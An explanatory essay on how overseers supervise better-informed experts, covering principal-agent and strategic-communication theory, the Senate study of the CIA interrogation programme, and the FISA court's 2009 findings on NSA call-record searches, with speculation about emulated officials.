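# Expertise asymmetry between overseers and overseen: the record of existing institutions and its lessons for emulated officials

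## What makes it hard to supervise people who know more than you

Whether to ban asbestos depends largely on how many cancers a ban would prevent and what it would cost manufacturers and their customers. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is better placed than Congress to estimate both, which is the usual argument for leaving the decision to the agency. But the EPA's staff may care more about the cancers, and less about the costs, than the median member of Congress does. They might then ban asbestos where a fully informed Congress would not, and Congress would struggle to notice because it depends on the EPA for the facts. Stephenson (2007), in *Bureaucratic Decision Costs and Endogenous Agency Expertise*, uses this case to make the general point that the gap in knowledge that justifies delegating a decision to an agency also makes the agency hard to monitor.

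In much of modern government, overseers such as legislatures, courts, regulators and committees must check and correct the work of offices or firms (the overseen) that have more knowledge and skill in their field than the overseers do. This expertise asymmetry leaves the overseer unable to judge the work directly. A senator on an intelligence committee is in this position, and so is an aviation inspector reviewing a manufacturer's flight-control software.

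A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. No emulation of a human exists. If one ever held public authority, it might have a far larger advantage over its overseers than human experts do, because it might think much faster and be more capable than they are. The closest evidence on whether anyone could hold it to account comes from institutions that supervise human experts, and applying that evidence to emulations requires inference.

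### The principal-agent problem

Economists and political scientists describe delegation as a relation between a principal, who hands over a task, and an agent, who carries it out. The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting an agent, who has their own aims and information, to serve the principal's aims. *Introduction to the American Political Process* (Magazinnik, 2020), a lecture course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the examples of a manager and an employee, a president and an executive agency, and Congress and the bureaucracy.

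The overseer is ignorant in two ways. Hidden information is what the overseen knows and the overseer does not, such as the true cost of an asbestos ban. Hidden action is what the overseen does and the overseer cannot observe, such as whether the EPA's analysts studied the ban carefully or rushed. The resulting problems are called adverse selection and moral hazard, terms that come from insurance. Adverse selection occurs when smokers, who know they are bad risks, are the keenest buyers of health insurance. Moral hazard occurs when drivers take less care on the road because they are insured. In government, people with extreme views may seek posts where they can act on them, and officials may slack off once they have the job.

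Early in the twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber argued that a political master who confronts trained officials is an amateur among professionals. He thought it made little difference whether the master was a parliament, an elected president or a hereditary monarch. He also argued that officials widen the gap on purpose by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret and by resisting when a parliament tries to learn from its own experts. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them.

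Weber thought that a constitutional king often controls his officials better than an absolute monarch does. Neither is an expert, but the constitutional king hears public criticism of the administration, while the absolute monarch learns about it only from his own officials.

In 1971 the American economist William Niskanen modelled how a government bureau could use its knowledge of costs to get a larger budget. In his model, the bureau is the only supplier of a service and the legislature is the only buyer. The bureau knows roughly what the service is worth to the legislature, and it alone knows what the service costs to produce. It offers one programme at one budget, which the legislature can only accept or reject. Since the head of the bureau wants the largest budget possible, he proposes the largest programme that the legislature would still prefer to nothing, so the programme costs about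 as much as it is worth. A legislature that knew the costs would ask for a smaller programme and be better off.

Both arguments assume that the overseer stays ignorant. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, instead model the conditions under which legislators adapt to bureaucratic expertise. In their models, delegation produces better government under some conditions and amounts to abdication under others. They object to scholars who assume that bureaucrats will use their expertise to mislead legislators, and who conclude that to delegate is to abdicate. They also object to scholars who point to how much oversight legislatures carry out and assume that it is enough. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, a recent article in the *American Political Science Review*, describes the empirical debate over whether legislatures control bureaucracies as unresolved after decades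 of research.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Whether overseers can learn enough depends heavily on how they get their information. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two methods. In police-patrol oversight, the overseer inspects a sample of the work on its own initiative by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, making field observations and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, the overseer investigates when third parties or insiders complain. Most of the legislature's effort in this second method comes beforehand, when it gives citizens and interest groups access to information, standing to challenge an agency in court, and help organising.

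McCubbins and Schwartz argue that legislators prefer alarms because they want credit that will help them win re-election. A member on patrol may spend hours on agency conduct that troubles no constituent. A patrol also covers only a sample of that conduct and can miss a violation that badly hurts somebody, whereas the injured party has a strong reason to report it. With alarms, the burden of watching falls mostly on the groups that complain and on the courts. McCubbins and Schwartz conclude that a Congress that holds few patrols may not be neglecting its duty, and that the bureaucracy may be highly accountable to it.

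Alarms also help an overseer who knows less than the overseen, because the complainant brings expertise. A manufacturer that fights an asbestos ban will pay for its own toxicologists. But alarms work only if somebody outside the agency sees the harm, recognises it and is free to speak. If the work is secret, or the harm is spread thinly over people who never learn its cause, there may be nobody to raise the alarm. When somebody does, the legislator must still judge between a complainant and an agency that both know more than the legislator does.

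Congress also carries out a great deal of oversight without any complaint to prompt it, which fits the theory badly. Magazinnik sets beside the theory a criticism by the political scientist Rachel Potter, who argues that agencies respond to the procedures their overseers design and often have the advantage of moving first. For example, the Department of Health and Human Services wrote the rule that required American insurers to cover contraception without charge to the patient. The Affordable Care Act, at more than 2,400 pages, leaves the point open. Once such a rule is in force, Congress is reacting to a decision the agency has already made.

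### How much a biased expert can say

Patrols and alarms take somebody's time and money. Asking the expert takes the least of both. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much an overseer can learn from the answer when the expert has different aims and can shade the truth without penalty.

Suppose a decision is a number between 0 and 1, such as how strict a safety limit should be. The best value for the overseer is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range, and only the expert knows what it is. The expert wants the decision to be 0.1 higher than that value. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and what that side wants. Both sides know all of this, including the 0.1 difference.

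An overseer can't rely on exact reports from an expert who wants the overseer's estimate to be 0.1 too high. If the overseer adopts whatever number the expert gives, an expert who sees 0.5 will report 0.6. If the overseer foresees this and subtracts 0.1, the expert will add another 0.1 to compensate, and the reports soon become uninformative.

A vaguer report survives. Let the expert say only "below *t*" or "above *t*". An overseer who believes the report picks the middle of the interval, which is *t*/2 for the lower one and (1 + *t*)/2 for the upper. The expert has no reason to lie if an expert who sees exactly *t* is indifferent between the two decisions, and that happens when the expert's favourite decision, *t* + 0.1, lies halfway between them:

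*t* + 0.1 = (2*t* + 1)/4, which gives *t* = 0.3.

The expert can credibly say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the overseer responds by choosing 0.15 or 0.65 respectively. An expert who sees 0.2 wants the overseer to choose 0.3. The expert does better by reporting honestly, because the overseer then chooses 0.15, which is 0.15 away from what the expert wants, while a lie would lead the overseer to choose 0.65, which is 0.35 away.

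For a general difference in aims *b*, the cut-off is 0.5 − 2*b*. It falls to zero when *b* reaches 0.25, and at or above that value the expert can say nothing credible. Finer reports need closer aims, because each interval has to be longer than the one below it by 4*b*. Three intervals fit only if *b* is less than one twelfth, or about 0.083, so an expert with a difference of 0.1 can use only two. The table shows the most informative reporting that the model allows for four values of *b*. The errors are root-mean-square values, and an overseer who hears nothing has an error of 0.29.

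| Difference in aims | Distinct reports the expert can credibly make | Overseer's error after hearing the report | Overseer's error if the expert decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 1 (no information) | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Even a small difference in aims keeps an expert from conveying much of what they know. The expert in the worked example knows the state exactly, and their aims differ from the overseer's by only a tenth of the range, yet they can convey only the answer to one yes-or-no question. When the difference is a hundredth of the range, they can convey only which of seven grades the state falls in. The last column helps explain why overseers are tempted to delegate outright, since in every row the overseer does better by letting the expert decide than by taking advice and keeping the decision. Delegating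 stops being better once the difference passes 0.29. The overseer therefore has to know how large the difference is, and in practice that is hidden too.

Crawford and Sobel show that the pattern holds beyond these numbers. In a broad class of cases, the expert reports only which interval the state lies in, and, under further assumptions, the overseer does better as the two sides' aims come closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in one of the proofs and repaired it, so the theorem still holds.

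The model leaves out any check on the expert's word. Suppose that the overseer takes exact reports at face value but inspects one in ten, and can tell on inspection whether a report was true. A successful lie gains the expert 0.01 (the square of 0.1). If the overseer corrects the decision whenever it catches a lie, a penalty above 0.09, nine times the gain, is enough to make honesty the better choice. Occasional inspections backed by a sufficient penalty could therefore recover everything that the expert knows. But this works only if the overseer can recognise a false report when it inspects one, and an expertise asymmetry takes away that ability.

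An overseer could instead appoint experts who share its aims, but a model by Sean Gailmard and John Patty suggests there may not be enough of them. Government pays less than private firms, so officials have little reason to spend years acquiring expertise unless it gives them influence over policy. That influence attracts people who care strongly about policy ("zealots", in the model), while the rest ("slackers") are there for the salary. In this model, a government can have clerks with little expertise and high turnover, or skilled officials with strong preferences of their own, but it cannot have neutral competence. Stephenson reviews work by Jonathan Bendor and Adam Meirowitz in which a legislature may even prefer a delegate whose views are relatively far from its own, because only such a person will bother to find things out. This conflicts with Crawford and Sobel's finding that experts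 give more informative reports when their aims are close to the overseer's. Regulators can also come to share the aims of the industry they oversee. Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima is a standard example of regulatory capture, in which a regulator persistently serves the industry's interests over the public's.

An overseer who cannot judge a decision can still judge how the agency made it (process-based oversight) or wait for the results (outcome-based oversight), as governments do when they give an independent central bank an inflation target. Stephenson's model concerns process. An overseer can add procedural hurdles to issuing a new regulation in the hope that the agency will do more research first, but this can backfire. Research is most useful to an agency that is undecided. If the EPA would ban asbestos even without further study, extra hurdles bring it closer to indecision,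 so it studies more. If it would otherwise leave asbestos alone, the same hurdles move it further from acting, so it studies less. The overseer therefore needs to know which way the agency already leans to choose the right procedure.

### Whole brain emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. Both match a brain's outputs, but a simulation can do so by any means, while an emulation runs the same internal causal processes at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer would find the memory or report that it was not there. The distinction would matter for an emulated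 official, meaning an emulation that holds public authority, because whoever appointed it would be relying on the emulated person's judgement in situations that no diary covers.

The case for giving emulated people authority starts by comparing them with other forms of artificial intelligence (AI). *Whole brain emulation*, a profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, offers two of its premises: an emulation could inherit human motives, and people have long experience of understanding human minds. The profile does not propose putting emulations in office, and it somewhat weakens both premises by noting that human motives might not last in a digital environment and that humans can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel anyway. Maximilian Schons, who led the emulation report, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that he took up the subject hoping to make AI safer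 by giving it human thought and behaviour, but is now less sure of the idea because AI is developing so fast.

Emulations would also be software, so their owners could run them faster and copy them. The speed-up factor is how many times faster than a biological human an emulation thinks. At a factor of 1,000, an emulation would live through 1,000 subjective days in one calendar day, and an official who reported to a committee once a month would live through about 82 years between meetings. Copies of one trained person could fill a whole department, or work for human overseers as emulated staff, meaning analysts, auditors and advisers. Hardware limits both speed and copying. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates very roughly that a human-scale model would need 10 billion billion operations a second and one to three petabytes of memory. A speed-up of 1,000 would multiply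 the operations needed per second by about 1,000.

As of autumn 2026, brain emulation research has reached the fruit fly. On 3 September, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete wiring map of a male fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, which human experts had checked. Emulating a brain takes more than a wiring map, including the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the living brain at work. Biologists have long had the full wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, but nobody has managed to emulate its brain activity from it, according to Davy Deng, a doctoral student interviewed for the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* A start-up, Eon Systems, has claimed a full fly emulation in a simulated body. According to The Decoder's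 *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model rested on work already published in 2024, and the company had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) reports scientists' estimate that full emulations of a fly and a larval zebrafish are three to eight years away.

Mouse research is less advanced. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a much bigger model of the mouse cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections. But it drew on general databases of cell types and connections, so it is not a copy of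 any one animal. Forecasts for a complete mouse wiring map range from about five years and $100 million (Schons) to 10 or 15 years (researchers cited by the McGovern Institute). Eon has said that it will emulate a whole mouse brain within two years. In humans, the largest mapped sample that Zanichelli and colleagues report is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and experts have fully checked 104 of its neurons. Schons and the Allen Institute both put a human emulation a few decades away.

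## Congress and the CIA's detention and interrogation programme

Until the mid-1970s, Congress largely trusted the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to regulate itself. Subcommittees of the two armed services committees nominally oversaw it, but many people thought they were too close to the agency to be objective. In 1974 the press reported that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. The next year each chamber set up a temporary committee to investigate. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did the same in 1977. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, the intelligence act for 1981 required the agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant planned activities.

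Secrecy leaves these committees with few fire alarms, since a prisoner in a secret jail abroad can't complain to a senator. Harry Reid, then the Senate majority leader, argued that nobody outside the two committees, including the press and other senators, can investigate the CIA (Reid (2014), in *CIA Oversight Report*). Oversight therefore depends on patrols, which an observer quoted by the Congressional Research Service calls "rather desultory" until a scandal or an intelligence failure shocks members into action. The observer counts five such shocks between the 1970s and the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons.

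The attacks of 11 September 2001 were one of the five. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission, which investigated them, called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and blamed members' unfamiliarity with the subject and the need for secrecy. It recommended a single joint committee or, failing that, committees that controlled the agencies' money as well as reviewing their work. It also recommended abolishing the limits on how long members could serve on the intelligence committees.

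### Why members know so little

Agencies withhold information from Congress, but Zegart argues in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* that Congress itself causes much of the weakness in its oversight. Legislators can bring expertise with them, learn on the job or hire expert staff. She finds that all three work worse for intelligence than for domestic policy.

Only 2 of the 535 members of the 111th Congress (2009–2011) had ever worked in an intelligence agency. By contrast, a third or more of armed services committee members typically have military experience. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, said that learning the basics usually took half of a committee member's eight-year term.

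Few members stayed long enough to make much use of what they had learned. From 1975 to 2008, 15% of the Senate intelligence committee's members served for ten years or more, against 30% on armed services and 31% on banking. In the House, the figures were 5%, 32% and 23%. Part of this gap arose because both intelligence committees had term limits for most of the period. Staff did not make up the difference, since the Senate intelligence committee's full-time staff fell from 40 in 1977 to 34 in 2007, while the armed services staff grew by 59%. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had been unable to audit the CIA for more than forty years because the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department objected.

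The House intelligence committee held 23 hearings in 2005, counting secret ones, while the foreign affairs committee held 104. As Zegart acknowledges, hearings are a crude measure of oversight. The count leaves out phone calls between staff, and the prospect of a hearing can deter an agency from doing something.

She attributes all this to electoral incentives. Iowa's senators learn about farming because the state's farmers vote and supply free information through their organisations. No state has a similar concentration of people who care about intelligence. Of the 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory, only 4% dealt with foreign policy of any kind. Members of the intelligence committees also can't tell voters much about their work. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said that no member "ever gets a bridge built or a road paved" by serving on one. Even when the agencies hand over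 documents, members have to read them in a secure room, and one committee staffer estimated that fewer than half of members did.

Zegart also argues that members like term limits because they can then move to committees that do more for their constituents. This part of the argument is weaker, because members who want to leave can usually seek another assignment, so a limit mainly affects those who want to stay. The usual justification for the limits is that long service brings members too close to the agencies, a reasonable worry given how the armed services subcommittees behaved before 1975. Zegart replies that the armed services committees face the same danger today and have no term limits.

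The Senate abolished its term limit for intelligence committee members in October 2004, but the House has kept one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Rules Governing House Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures* (2025), House members may serve on the intelligence committee in no more than four Congresses out of any six, or eight years in twelve. The chair and the senior minority member are exempt. Mike Turner, who had joined the committee in 2015, lost the chair in January 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he then had to leave the committee because his time as an ordinary member had run out.

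Knowledge alone would not have given the intelligence committees control, because the appropriations committees decide how much money the agencies get. In 2004 Senator John D. Rockefeller IV revealed that the Senate intelligence committee had voted twice, with support from both parties, to end a secret satellite programme. The New York Times reported that the programme's cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion and that the satellite could take pictures only in daylight and clear weather. The appropriations committees overruled the intelligence committee both times. According to Zegart, intelligence officials routinely went to the appropriators when the intelligence committees threatened a programme. In October 2004, before Rockefeller spoke out, the Senate voted 73 to 24 against a proposal to give its intelligence committee power over appropriations.

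### Who learned what, and when

On 17 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the CIA to capture and detain people who posed a continuing threat of violence to Americans. The authorisation did not mention interrogation. The CIA took custody of its first detainee, Abu Zubaydah, in the spring of 2002. On 1 August the Justice Department approved the use on him of ten coercive methods, which the CIA called "enhanced interrogation techniques". The CIA kept detainees awake for up to 180 hours and slammed them against walls. It also waterboarded detainees, and in its own records described one case as a "series of near drownings".

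The CIA held at least 119 people and is known to have used the techniques on 39 of them. The table shows when the agency first told other parts of government about the techniques, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014).

| Overseer | First CIA briefing | What had already happened |
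|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the Senate intelligence committee | September 2002 | The CIA had used the techniques on Abu Zubaydah |
| CIA inspector general | After a detainee's death in November 2002 | The CIA had held at least 22 people |
| Secretaries of state and defence | September 2003 | The programme had run for more than a year |
| The president | April 2006, according to CIA records | The CIA had used the techniques on 38 of the 39 |
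| The full Senate intelligence committee | 6 September 2006 | The CIA had taken custody of 117 of the 119 |

The White House caused part of this delay by ordering that the two secretaries not be told the details before September 2003. According to an internal CIA email, the White House feared that Secretary of State Colin Powell would "blow his stack".

According to the study, the CIA obstructed the Senate committee. Graham, its chairman in 2002, asked for more information after his first briefing. The CIA did not reply, and its officials noted in internal messages that he would be leaving the committee in January 2003. Rapid turnover on the committee therefore directly weakened oversight, because the agency could wait for a difficult questioner to leave. In 2006 the CIA refused to provide the full committee with documents that Rockefeller, its vice chairman, had sought. The CIA did not brief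 the full committee until a few hours before Bush disclosed the secret prisons in a speech.

The CIA told those it did brief that the techniques worked. As evidence, it listed terrorist plots it had stopped and terrorists it had caught. It claimed that the techniques had supplied "otherwise unavailable" information and saved lives, and it warned White House officials that ending the programme would lead to more deaths, possibly many. The programme's legality depended partly on these claims. Justice Department lawyers had advised in 2002 that necessity might justify methods that would otherwise break the law against torture. In 2005 and 2007 they relied on the CIA's examples when they again found the techniques lawful.

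Once it knew more, Congress passed a bill in February 2008 that would have restricted the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual. President Bush vetoed it in March.

### From the tapes to the cables

The committee's inquiry began with a report in The New York Times on 7 December 2007 that CIA officers had in 2005 destroyed videotapes of the interrogations of Abu Zubaydah and another detainee, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. Four days later Hayden, by then the CIA's director, told the committee that the agency had thought this acceptable partly because Congress had never asked for the tapes, which the committee had not known existed. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee from 2009, later said CIA records showed that the agency had destroyed the tapes shortly after its lawyers worried that Congress might find out about them.

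At the same hearing, Hayden offered the committee the cables officers had sent to headquarters about the interrogations, calling them "a more than adequate representation of the tapes". Four staff members, two from each party, read them. They found that officers had interrogated detainees around the clock, combining techniques and repeating them many times, which was very different from what Hayden had told the committee. They also found no sign that the techniques had produced the intelligence the CIA credited them with. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the whole programme.

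The CIA insisted that the staff work in a building it leased rather than in the committee's own offices. Between early 2009 and late 2012, a small team went through more than six million pages there, including cables, emails, internal memos and records of online chats. In August 2009 the Justice Department widened a criminal inquiry to cover the interrogations. The CIA then declined to make its employees appear before the committee, and the Republicans withdrew from the work because of the inquiry. The team did not interview CIA officers, but used interviews that the CIA's inspector general and oral history programme had already recorded.

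The committee approved the study by 9 votes to 6 in December 2012. It released a summary of about 500 pages on 9 December 2014, with 7% of the text blacked out. The full study, which runs to more than 6,700 pages, remained classified.

### Testing the 20 successes

The investigators checked the 20 successes that the CIA had cited most often and prominently against the agency's records. They applied the CIA's own standard, which the Justice Department had accepted: the techniques had to have produced information that no other source could have provided. A claim failed if the detainee had given the information before the CIA used the techniques on him, if the government already had it from another source, or if it had nothing to do with the success.

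The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found all 20 of the CIA's claims "wrong in fundamental respects". Some of the plots in those claims had never been feasible. The National Security Archive's *Torture Report Finally Released* (2014) notes that eight of the claims were the CIA's main examples and twelve were secondary, and that their analysis is the longest section of the summary, at more than 200 pages.

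Six Republican members dissented. In *Minority Views*, Chambliss, Burr and colleagues (2014) re-examined 17 of the 20 cases and concluded that many of the study's own claims were inaccurate. For example, they argued that Abu Zubaydah had told interrogators in August 2002 how he would find certain al-Qaeda members in Karachi, and that this prompted the Pakistani raids that caught Ramzi bin al-Shibh, another senior member, three weeks later. The study had found no connection between Abu Zubaydah's information and the capture.

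In the case of Jose Padilla, an alleged al-Qaeda operative, the same records could support both sides. The CIA credited its enhanced interrogation techniques with identifying him. According to the study, however, Abu Zubaydah had named Padilla in April 2002 to Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) agents who were building rapport with him, more than three months before the Justice Department approved the techniques. The minority calculated from the cables that interrogators had kept Abu Zubaydah awake for 126.5 of the 136 hours up to 21 April, when he gave the information. On that view, the information came during enhanced interrogation and the CIA deserved the credit.

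The minority is right that "rapport-building" badly describes the questioning of a man who had hardly slept in more than five days. But its argument also implies that the CIA was using severe sleep deprivation months before any lawyer had approved it.

There was a broader disagreement about what should count as success. The study gave no credit for information that confirmed something the government already had. Chambliss and colleagues objected that such information can be valuable, since a detainee may explain what an earlier report meant. They would have judged the programme by measures such as how much it improved the CIA's understanding of terrorist networks. Those measures would be a sensible way to find out whether the interrogations produced anything useful, but they would not support the CIA's claim to Congress and the Justice Department that the information was unavailable elsewhere.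 The study's method therefore suits its finding that the CIA made inaccurate claims better than its wider finding that the techniques were ineffective.

Counting the detainees who produced intelligence doesn't settle the wider question. The study pointed out that 7 of the 39 detainees on whom the CIA used the techniques produced none. The minority replied that 82% therefore produced some, compared with 57.5% of the other detainees. But the two groups aren't comparable, because the CIA chose whom to use the techniques on, presumably based partly on who knew most. The minority accepted that these figures are of little use in judging the value of the information.

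### Objections to the study's method

Chambliss and his colleagues had a strong complaint about the lack of interviews, since a cable records what an officer chose to write, and only the officer can explain what he meant or left out. The Justice Department closed its inquiry in August 2012, more than three months before the committee voted, so the minority thought there had been time to call witnesses. Feinstein answered that the research was largely finished by then and that the existing interviews covered the same ground.

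The dissenters also objected that the investigators had initially requested the emails of only 64 people, although the programme employed hundreds over eight years. The committee did not let the intelligence agencies check the draft for errors before it voted, and members had little time to read it. The text often made absolute claims, such as that the records contained "no indication" of something, which a single counter-example could disprove. It contained no recommendations, although the committee's terms of reference had called for them. According to the CIA, the exercise cost more than $40 million.

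The minority conceded that the CIA had made some inaccurate claims about effectiveness, including errors in notes for a 2007 briefing of the president. But it rejected the conclusion that the agency had actively misled policymakers, and it listed the finding that the CIA had impeded Congress among eight it considered erroneous.

The CIA sent its response in June 2013, based partly on comments from officials who had worked on the programme. When the summary came out, John Brennan, by then the agency's director, said that the CIA had made mistakes, especially early on, when it was unprepared to hold detainees. He denied that it had systematically and intentionally misled Congress. He also maintained that detainees on whom it used the techniques had provided useful intelligence, although he thought nobody could know whether the techniques were the reason. This was a weaker claim than the CIA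 had made to its overseers while the programme was running. Time reported that other current and former officials went further, arguing that the programme had produced much of the information used to break up al-Qaeda's central leadership.

Brennan's view of the study was also mixed. Before his confirmation as director, he called the language of its summary "rather damning", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Look Back at Congressional Oversight of Intelligence, 2011-2012*. He also told Saxby Chambliss, the committee's senior Republican, that it read like a "prosecutor's brief".

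The two sides disagree about how seriously the committee took the CIA's response. Feinstein said that her staff had corrected one bullet point, which did not affect the findings, and had recorded other disagreements in the study. The minority said that the majority had largely ignored the response and had spent much of the nearly 60 hours of meetings criticising it. However, the minority's own footnotes show that the committee softened some disputed passages before publication.

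### The search of the committee's computers

Because the staff worked in a CIA building, they used a computer network that the CIA had set up, part of which was reserved for them. On the network they found internal CIA summaries of the same records, known as the Panetta review after Leon Panetta, the director who had commissioned it. Feinstein said the review agreed with the committee on important points that the CIA's official response disputed. The CIA said it had never meant to share the review, and The Intercept (2014) described it as a critical internal report that the agency had reportedly withheld from the investigators.

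In January 2014 Brennan told Feinstein and Chambliss that CIA personnel had searched the committee's part of the network to learn how the staff had obtained the review. Feinstein protested publicly in March that the search might have violated the constitutional separation of powers. The CIA had asked the Justice Department to consider whether her staff had broken the law. The department declined to pursue either side. In July the CIA's inspector general concluded that five agency employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files, and Brennan apologised. He appointed a review board, which later recommended that none of them be disciplined.

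The Republican minority criticised alleged misconduct by both the majority's staff and CIA employees. Whether or not the staff did anything wrong, the people investigating the CIA worked in a building and on a network that it controlled, and it used that control to look at their files.

### One source for every overseer

Congress was one of several bodies meant to check the programme. The Justice Department reviewed its legality, the White House supervised it, and the CIA's inspector general examined it in 2004. But all depended on the CIA for facts. The Justice Department did not verify what the agency told it. The inspector general's review repeated some of the agency's inaccurate statements, and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all the intelligence agencies, did the same in 2006. The government lawyers' approval and the president's support therefore added little independent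 evidence, though they might have reassured a senator.

Zegart argues that full disclosure would not greatly improve oversight on its own, because what members learn from a briefing depends on the questions they ask. The interrogation case partly supports her. The CIA had once told Congress that inhumane techniques "do not produce intelligence" and would probably lead to false answers, and a member who remembered that statement could have asked in 2002 what had changed. But expertise would not have revealed that the tapes existed or corrected a false account of what happened in a secret prison. The senators' main problem was hidden action. Once their staff had the cables, they could see without special training that the briefings had been wrong.

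The cables were more revealing than the briefings because officers had written them to run the programme, and had less reason to make it look good to Congress. They recorded doubts that never reached the overseers. One interrogator wrote that the programme was heading for a train wreck and that he intended to get off first. But the CIA had shaped this record too. According to the National Security Archive, the head of the CIA's counterterrorism operations reprimanded officers at one site for protesting, and told them not to speculate in cables about whether their activities were legal. At the prison where the detainee died in November 2002, officers kept few formal records.

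The committee got the cables only because a newspaper had exposed the destruction of the tapes and Hayden offered the cables as a substitute. This came more than five years after the committee's leaders were first briefed. President Barack Obama had already ended the programme by the time the committee voted, in March 2009, to investigate all of it.

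## The US surveillance court and the NSA's telephone records

In 1978, Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to decide when the government may carry out surveillance in the United States to collect foreign intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the government must normally show probable cause to believe that a target is a foreign power or its agent. The judge hears only the government's side, and the rulings are secret. Unlike the congressional intelligence committees, the court can refuse permission in advance and hold people in contempt if they disobey. But its judges, like most members of those committees, rarely have a background in intelligence work.

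In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to receive daily copies of telephone companies' call records. These showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Nearly all the records concerned people whom the FBI was not investigating. In its *Order* of 2 March 2009, the court wrote that this alone would ordinarily be reason enough to refuse. It had agreed because officials swore that the NSA needed the whole archive to track terrorists who disguised their communications, and because the government proposed strict rules for searching it. Each authorisation lasted about 90 days, and to renew it the government had to report on how the NSA had applied the rules.

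Under the most important rule, an analyst could start a search from a number only if known facts gave rise to a reasonable, articulable suspicion that it was associated with particular terrorist groups. "Articulable" means the analyst must be able to state the facts, so a hunch isn't enough. For an American number, the NSA's lawyers also had to confirm that the suspicion did not rest solely on speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects. The analyst could then list the numbers in contact with the first one, and the numbers in contact with those.

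### The alert list

Before the first order, the NSA had built an "alert list" of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Every day a computer compared the list with the incoming call records and notified analysts of any matches. The NSA did not let analysts trace a matching number's contacts through the archive unless the number had met the standard. But the comparison was itself a search, and the court's rule covered it. On 15 January 2009 the list held 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935, or 11%, had met the standard.

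The NSA had told the court something different. In its first report, in August 2006, it said that the list held 3,980 numbers and that every foreign one had met the standard. At a hearing the day the government filed the report, an NSA witness affirmed that it was accurate to the best of the witness's knowledge. Every later report, up to December 2008, gave a similar description, and the court renewed the order about ten times during that period.

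The court did hear about smaller violations. In October 2008 the government reported that 31 analysts had unknowingly searched the archive over five days in April, using 2,373 foreign numbers nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA retrained them and changed the software so that they had to switch on access deliberately. One analyst then failed to install the new version, and two others searched with 280 more unchecked numbers despite the changes.

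Justice Department lawyers spotted the problem with the alert list at a meeting with NSA staff on 9 January 2009, according to the agency's internal review, NSA (2009). The department told the court six days later. The NSA replaced the alert list with about 27,000 supposedly approved numbers, but this also broke the rules because its lawyers had never reviewed about 600 of them, all American. The agency shut the alert process down on 24 January.

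The court demanded an explanation, which the government filed on 17 February. The next day NSA staff found that another automated tool had been searching the archive with unapproved numbers since May 2006. The tool combined the court-ordered records with other data without showing which was which. Analysts who had no authority to use the archive had therefore been getting results from it without knowing it.

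Judge Reggie Walton responded on 2 March. He wrote that the NSA had broken the rules so often that this part of the programme had "never functioned effectively". He let the NSA keep collecting the records because the government insisted they were vital to national security, but he barred it from searching them for intelligence without the court's approval in each case. If there was an imminent threat to life, the NSA could search first, but had to tell the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day. Before he would consider restoring normal access, the agency had to finish examining its whole system, and officials had to swear that they had tested any technical fixes and shown them to work.

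The court approved the first batch of numbers on 17 March. By late June the NSA had examined 248 components of the system against 93 requirements and found nine further areas of concern. In September the court again let the agency decide which numbers met the standard. The public learned of the episode only in 2013, when the government released the documents after leaks by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor.

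### Deceit or ignorance

The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told the court that the people who reviewed the first report had understood its terms differently without noticing. Some staff believed the standard applied only to "archived" data, meaning records already stored in certain databases, and not to records still arriving. Alexander added that the NSA had had "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of how the system was built.

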